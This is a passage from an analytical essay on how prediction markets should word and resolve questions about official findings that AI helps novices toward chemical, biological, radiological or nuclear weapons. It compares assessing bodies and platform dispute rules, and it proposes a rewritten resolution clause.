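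The group's statement that AI tools "could be misused" to reduce the need for expertise is hedged and gives no baseline for comparison. The group also writes in its executive summary that recent advances "have significantly lowered barriers to adoption". This is close to the wording of Manifold's clause, but it refers to barriers to using AI, not to making weapons. A resolver who searched for "lowered barriers" could easily cite the wrong sentence. The group recognised that a single assessment could not remain sufficient, and recommended periodic reviews or new groups of experts. Until there is a new assessment, the March 2026 findings are a weak basis for resolving a question about later models.

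The 21% in the Delphi study is the most alarming number in the table, but it depends heavily on the definition of harm. An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or unquantifiable damage to civilisation. The category includes cyberattacks and autonomous weapons as well as biological and chemical weapons, so a cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses would count even if nobody died.

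The biosecurity study's estimate for a human-caused epidemic was 0.3% a year, or about 1.5% over five years if the risk stayed constant. That is a fourteenth of the Delphi figure. The epidemic estimate covers one kind of event and is a median, while the Delphi figure is an average. If eight panelists said 1% and one said 60%, the median would be 1% and the average nearly 8%. These differences make it hard to tell how much of the gap reflects real disagreement.

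Saeri and colleagues also found that the highest-ranked risks changed when they asked the question differently. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. A forecasting question on which risk appeared most often in the experts' top three would therefore resolve in favour of weapons and cyberattacks, but one on whether most of the experts included that risk would resolve NO.

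## Rules for hedged and conflicting findings

A question writer can choose among several authorities, and each has different weaknesses:

| Authority | Reliability | Consistency | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | Runs no tests; relies on published studies, including developers' own | Weak on biology, where the wording softened as evidence grew; better on cyber | Fairly low: companies and governments comment on drafts but cannot block them |
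| UK AISI | Runs its own tests, but withholds the success rates in its study of novices | Fairly good: revises estimates openly, though its summaries and reports differ | Medium: needs developers' cooperation and belongs to a government department that also promotes AI |
| CAISI | Estimates of capability are close to other bodies'; no uplift studies | Uses the same capability tests on all models, but publishes mostly on Chinese ones | High: its mandate includes promoting American AI |
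| NCSC | Hard to check, because some of its evidence is classified | Fair: prints a probability scale but doesn't always use it | Medium: part of an intelligence agency |
| Developers' ratings | Best access to the models, but some ratings are only precautions | Weak: OpenAI changed its scale while a question was open | Very high: they rate their own products |
| Convened panel | Untested at reading trials; experts predicted one badly | No record to compare | Depends on who picks the members |

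The authorities differ most on exposure. They are closer on reliability because none of the government bodies has published a controlled laboratory trial of novices. Exposure also affects the weight of findings and silence differently. If CAISI announced that an American model helps novices make weapons, the finding would be strong evidence because it would go against CAISI's commercial mandate, while silence about the same model would be weak evidence.

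### How many separate opinions there are

Naming more authorities as judges helps less than it seems to, because they share people and evidence. UK AISI supplies most of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio chairs both that report and, jointly, the United Nations panel. UK AISI and CAISI have signed a joint assessment. Later reviews will probably cite the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the Frontier Model Forum helped fund.

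The authorities also rely on developers' data. Bengio and colleagues' summary of biological risk includes, as a main point, that developers added safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Developers, in turn, receive results from the AI Security Institute. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. A developer might therefore rate a model High because of the institute's unpublished tests, and the Report might then cite that rating. A resolver would then count the institute, the developer and the Report as three authorities, although all three relied on the same tests.

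A formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose n authorities make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Averaging their estimates then removes only as much error as averaging this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four authorities with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6, independent authorities. Including more at the same correlation adds little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

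Nobody has measured ρ for these bodies. The formula is exact only for averages of numerical estimates, so it is a rough guide for YES or NO findings. It is still a reason to look for authorities that use different evidence, because two authorities with ρ = 0.2 count as about 1.7 independent ones, slightly more than the four above.

### One authority, several or a ranked list

Manifold's CBRN market resolves YES if any one of its four authorities announces uplift. Suppose each has a 50% chance of announcing uplift if it is real and a 5% chance if it is not, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one announces it is then 94% if uplift is real and 19% if it is not. A forecaster who starts at 50% should therefore move to 83% after a YES, compared with 91% if the question had named only one authority.

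A rule that resolves a question YES if any one listed body finds uplift rarely misses real uplift, but each body added to the list makes a false YES more likely. The rule also rewards forecasters for identifying the least cautious body, and it ignores contrary findings from the others.

A majority rule would instead miss most real uplift. With the same numbers, at least three of the four bodies would announce uplift only 31% of the time when it is real and about one time in 2,000 when it is not. A YES would be nearly conclusive, but a NO would lower the estimated probability of uplift only from 50% to 41%. The rule would miss even more if some bodies published nothing. CAISI has published no uplift study, so a majority of all four would require the other three to agree. Counting only the bodies that have taken a position avoids this problem, but a single body could then decide the question.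 The question would also need a rule for ties, as the count of intelligence agencies on COVID-19 showed.

If the four authorities always repeated one another's findings, both rules would give the same result as naming a single authority. The more evidence the authorities share, the less the choice between the two rules matters.

With a ranked list, the resolver follows the highest-ranked body that has answered the question. This avoids both counting and conflicts, and it favors forecasters who know the top body's habits. But the criteria have to specify whether a hedge counts as an answer. If UK AISI is first and writes that AI "could" help novices, one resolver might stop there and answer NO, while another might move on to a clear finding from the second body. Anyone who wants to influence the result can also see from the list which body to pressure.

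Two prediction markets on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election illustrate the trade-off. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* describes a market with $6.15 million bet on it that resolved to the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, after days of uncertainty. The rules of a Manifold market on the same election named the national electoral council as the only source, which pointed to Nicolás Maduro. Manifold's wording gave a clear answer, but traders had to predict what the council would declare, regardless of who they believed had won the vote.

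Requiring agreement between bodies from different governments protects against pressure from any one government, but it also lets the more reluctant government prevent a YES by saying nothing. Suppose UK AISI has a 50% chance of announcing real uplift, and CAISI has the 24% chance used earlier for an American model. If they decide independently, there is only a 12% chance that both will announce it. Britain and the United States are close allies whose institutes share tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected bodies. A question writer who uses this rule should require separate documents based on separate data.

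A probability threshold, such as "likely or higher", handles hedged findings but not conflicting ones. It works well for the NCSC, which prints a scale for its probability words. The International AI Safety Report has used probability words without a scale, and UK AISI and CAISI have mostly not used them in their findings on novices. A threshold alone would resolve NO on nearly everything the two institutes have published on novices, including unhedged statements, so a question that names them needs a rule for sentences with no probability word.

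### Panels as a fallback

A panel can decide only the cases that the written rules leave open, which takes less work than having it decide every question. Forecasting platforms already have versions of this. Metaculus appoints Resolution Councils for questions that might be among the most important 1% on its site, and may replace a member who is unavailable. For other questions, Metaculus' *Question Writing* tells authors to leave resolution to the site's administrators, so an author can't give a panel the final say without the platform's approval.

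If a Manifold market's creator doesn't resolve it and the criteria are unclear, three moderators review it. Under Manifold's guidance, they cancel the market unless all three favour the same reading. Suppose an official body publishes a hedged sentence about uplift, and 80% of moderators would read it as a YES. Three moderators picked at random would all say YES 51% of the time and all say NO 1% of the time, so they would cancel the market the other 48% of the time.

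Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on events with real money, can send a disputed outcome to its Outcome Review Committee. The committee has 24 hours to decide, and its decision is final. That is very little time to work out whether a 100-page report describes uplift, though it may be enough to check a sports result.

Polymarket, another real-money market, leaves most resolutions to an outside system called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it. If someone disputes a second proposal, the holders of UMA's digital token vote on the outcome. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, notes that votes are weighted by how many tokens people hold and voters can lose tokens for opposing the majority. This rewards them for guessing how others will vote, which may differ from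 the best reading of the criteria.

Control of such a vote can also cost little compared with the money that depends on it. Shepstone estimates that a 51% share of UMA's tokens would have cost about $22 million in early 2026, when Polymarket held about $330 million. In March 2025, one holder controlled an estimated 25% of the vote on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump. The market resolved YES although nobody had confirmed a deal.

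Polymarket can clarify a market's rules after trading starts, as long as it doesn't change the question's basic intent. But Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications* reports that Polymarket may decline to do so in highly sensitive cases and leave the matter to UMA's voters. A market on biological weapons could easily be one of those cases.

### Annulment

Annulment protects forecasters from losing because of a badly written sentence. On Manifold, only moderators and staff can cancel a market. When they do, traders get their stakes back, but anyone who had already sold at a profit has to return the profit, which can leave them with a negative balance.

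The possibility of annulment changes what a forecast means. Suppose a question has a 20% chance of resolving YES, a 40% chance of NO and a 40% chance of annulment. The forecaster will get a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for YES, 0 for NO), with lower scores being better. If the forecast is q, the expected score is

0.2(1 − q)² + 0.4q²

because annulled questions add nothing. This is lowest at q = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. A reader who sees a forecast of 33% might conclude that an official finding of uplift has a one-in-three chance, when the forecaster thinks it has a one-in-five chance.

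If hedged findings lead to annulment, the question will produce no score in the cases where forecasts would have been most useful. People who expect to lose also have a reason to ask for annulment. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a commenter treats a trader's demand for cancellation as a strong sign that the market should not be cancelled.

### Resolving to a fraction

A question can resolve to a number between 0 and 1 instead of YES or NO. Manifold allows creators to resolve a market to a percentage if they have a good justification, though it recommends a full YES or NO. An uplift question could resolve to the probability that an authority assigns to uplift, so a finding of 65% would resolve it to 0.65.

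This looks like the natural way to handle a hedge, but it changes what forecasters have to predict. Start with an ordinary question that resolves according to whether uplift is real. If the forecaster gives uplift probability p and submits forecast q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is q = p, the forecaster's honest belief. Now suppose the question resolves to the authority's probability, r. The score becomes

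(q − r)²

which is lowest at q = r. The forecaster's own belief about uplift has dropped out. Someone who thinks uplift has an 80% chance but knows that the authority will write 30% would score 0.25 by submitting 80% and a perfect 0 by submitting 30%.

The forecaster usually won't know r in advance. The expected score is then (q − E[r])² plus the variance of r, where E[r] is the average value the forecaster expects, so the best forecast is E[r].

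This does little damage if forecasters expect the authority to weigh the evidence well. E[r] will then equal their own probability, because if they expected good evidence to move them in a known direction, they would already have moved. But if they expect political pressure to lower the authority's figure by 20 points, their forecasts will also be 20 points too low. They will score well for matching the lowered figure when the question resolves to it, and no one will be able to tell from the scores that the authority was wrong.

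When an authority writes "likely" without giving a number, the criteria could convert the word to the middle of its published range, which is 65% on the UK scale. "Can" and "could soon" have no published range, so they can't be converted this way.

A market can also settle at a fraction set by its own last price. *It's Not on the House*, an article by the law firm Steptoe, describes a dispute over markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl in February 2026. She danced briefly in the halftime show without a microphone. Polymarket resolved its market YES. Kalshi froze trading and settled at the last price, paying 26 cents for each YES contract and 74 cents for each NO. Kalshi's rules allow this when it can't determine the outcome. One trader who had bet on YES filed a complaint with the federal regulator.

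Settling at the last price spreads the losses, but it weakens the market if traders expect it. A contract bought at 26 cents pays back 26 cents, so nobody earns anything by correcting a wrong price. Someone who already holds YES contracts can gain by pushing the price up just before trading stops. In the Manifold discussion of cancelled markets, one user objected that the method "obviously would not work" once traders anticipated it. Another suggested using the price from before the problem became known. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that in March 2026 Kalshi wrote a similar rule into its rulebook for contracts about a person who dies, which settles them at the last price before the death.

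### Renamed bodies, revised statements and silence

Some disputes come from events that a question writer can foresee, such as a body closing or changing its name. If a source is defunct, obsolete or inadequate, Metaculus tries to replace it with a functional equivalent, unless the question rules this out. Kalshi can name a new source after trading has begun if the old one becomes unavailable or changes significantly. Neither policy determines whether an institute with the same staff and a new mandate, such as CAISI, is still the same source. Criteria that define the source as whichever body currently tests AI for dangerous capabilities leave less to argue about.

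Institutions also revise what they publish. In its terms for a sports draft contract, Kalshi ignores revisions made after the contract expires. Under the same rule, an uplift question would stay resolved as YES even if the institute withdrew its finding a week after the deadline. This is right if the question is about the statement itself, but awkward if the statement is a proxy for uplift. Metaculus lets a question resolve on early results and re-resolve if the final results differ. A question writer could allow for retractions in the same way.

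If an institute has said nothing by the deadline, the outcome can also depend on the question's wording. Metaculus may resolve a question as Ambiguous if the available material lacks the information needed to resolve it. "Will UK AISI state that AI has given novices uplift?" should resolve NO if the institute says nothing, while "Has AI given novices uplift, according to UK AISI?" could resolve NO or Ambiguous. Metaculus also warns against questions with no clear way to resolve NO, because forecasters then know that the only realistic outcomes are YES and annulment.

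Summaries and news reports can go beyond the text they describe. UK AISI found a 4.7-fold increase in the odds of a feasible virus protocol. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that this made a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to write one. If half of novices succeed without AI, that increase in the odds makes success only about 1.6 times as likely. A question with a threshold of "at least double" could therefore resolve YES on the news report and NO on the underlying data.

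Statements made before a question opened can also make it hard to resolve. Metaculus notes that a question about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city obviously means the next one after 1945. But a question about whether Facebook would add a certain feature resolved as Ambiguous, because Facebook had already added it and the question's author didn't know. Questions on uplift are closer to the Facebook case, since authorities have been publishing on the subject since 2024 and often repeat themselves.

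Criteria can't stop people from trading on findings they have seen early, but platforms can forbid it. Kalshi bars a source's employees from trading on contracts that rely on that source, along with anyone who has material non-public information or can influence the outcome. Such a ban would have covered the British officials who saw the Zero Energy results before the public did.

### The first clause rewritten

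The clause below replaces the first route to YES in Manifold's CBRN market. It covers the same subject but adds the rules that the original lacks:

> 1. This question resolves YES if, from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029 (UTC), a named authority publishes a finding that AI has materially increased novices' success at practical work needed to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, compared with internet access alone. Practical work includes harmless stand-in tasks but not written plans or answers.
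> 2. The named authorities are the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the International AI Safety Report. If one is renamed, merged or closed, whoever takes over its work on dangerous AI capabilities replaces it.
> 3. A novice is a person with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques tested. If the authority does not give the participants' experience, it is enough that it calls them "novices" or "non-experts".
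> 4. An increase is material if the authority calls it material, substantial or large, or reports that the share of novices who succeeded was at least twice as high with AI. Calling it "statistically significant" is not enough.
> 5. The finding must appear in the main text of a report, paper or technical post that the authority publishes in its own name. Summaries, press releases, forewords, interviews and reports of other people's opinions do not count.
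> 6. The finding must say that the increase has happened. Statements that it "can", "could", "may" or "might" happen, or that the authority "cannot rule out" an increase, do not count. A finding qualified as "likely", "probable" or stronger counts, at any confidence level.
> 7. A sentence repeated from before 2027 counts only if the authority cites new evidence for it. A finding withdrawn by the deadline does not count. Changes after the deadline have no effect.
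> 8. If another named authority finds by the deadline that AI gave no material increase on similar tasks, with the same or newer models, the panel in rule 9 decides which finding has better support. Silence and uncertainty are not contrary findings. A joint document counts as one finding.
> 9. If the resolver cannot settle a point under these rules, five experts decide it by majority vote within 60 days. The platform draws them at random from a list published when the question opens. If it cannot find five, it annuls the question.
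> 10. If no finding qualifies by the deadline, the question resolves NO.

The new clause drops the Frontier Model Forum because its members would be judging their own products. It still accepts a finding from any one authority, because the three bodies seldom study novices and would almost never form a majority. Rule 8 addresses the main weakness of accepting a single finding by sending real conflicts between findings to the panel.

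Rule 1 excludes written plans because the evidence on them differs so much from the evidence on laboratory work. A writer who cares more about planning could reverse it, which would make some of the results below harder to judge.

### Old and new clauses on the same statements

Suppose both clauses had been open from 1 January 2025, with the dates in the new one changed to match. The table applies them to statements published between then and February 2026:

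| Statement | Old clause, strict reading | Old clause, generous reading | New clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report, January 2025: AI is "lowering some barriers" for novices and experts | NO | YES | NO: gives no size |
| Report's Key Update, October 2025: AI "could soon assist" users | NO | Probably NO | NO: hedged |
| UK AISI, December 2025: "some of the barriers" to risky research "are eroding" | NO | Possibly YES | NO: gives no size |
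| UK AISI, December 2025: 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | NO | YES | NO: written work |
| UK AISI, December 2025: novices "can succeed" at hard laboratory tasks | NO | Possibly YES | NO: hedged, with no comparison |
| Report, February 2026: AI "can lower existing expertise barriers" | NO | Probably YES | NO: hedged |
| Report, February 2026: developers were unable to exclude meaningful help to novices | NO | Probably NO | NO: the developers' view, and hedged |

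The new clause gives NO for every statement, as does a strict reading of the old one. But two resolvers using the new clause should agree, whereas under the old one they could disagree on up to five of the seven statements.

The old clause provides no way to decide between two points in the January 2025 statement. Bengio put "lowering some barriers" in a box of key information, and the next point in the box was that the real-world impact of AI on weapons "remains unclear". Under the new clause, the resolver ignores the box and looks in the main text for a material increase in practical success, which the first edition doesn't report.

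The new clause can be more lenient than the old one. Suppose UK AISI wrote in 2027: "In our trial, 24% of novices with AI completed the laboratory task for recovering a virus, compared with 10% of those with the internet alone." A strict resolver might reject this statement under the old clause because it mentions neither barriers nor threats. Under the new clause, the question resolves YES because 24% is more than double 10%, provided that neither CAISI nor the Report publishes a contrary finding.

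The extra rules lengthen the clause from 35 words to more than 350. Few casual traders will read all ten rules, and someone who forecasts from the title may lose because of rule 5 or rule 7. A commenter on *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Harmful* warns that unambiguous criteria that also match the headline question are very hard to write, and that Metaculus sometimes resolves a question differently from the obvious answer because of a technicality. Checking the main text of a long report would also take longer than Metaculus' usual 15-minute limit.

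The new clause also makes a YES less likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that uplift is real. Under the old clause, a fairly generous resolver might have a 60% chance of finding a suitable statement if uplift is real and a 20% chance if it is not. Under the new clause, these might fall to 30% and 2%, which would lower the chance of a YES from 40% to 16%. A YES would then raise the forecaster's probability that uplift is real to 94%, rather than 75%, but a NO would lower it only to 42%, rather than 33%.

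A long run of NO resolutions under the new clause would therefore be weak evidence that AI doesn't help novices. It might mean only that no institute had run a large enough trial, or that one had and could not publish it. The market's other four routes to YES would also need rewriting, because a new export rule that mentioned amateurs could still resolve the market YES even after the panel had rejected an institute's finding.
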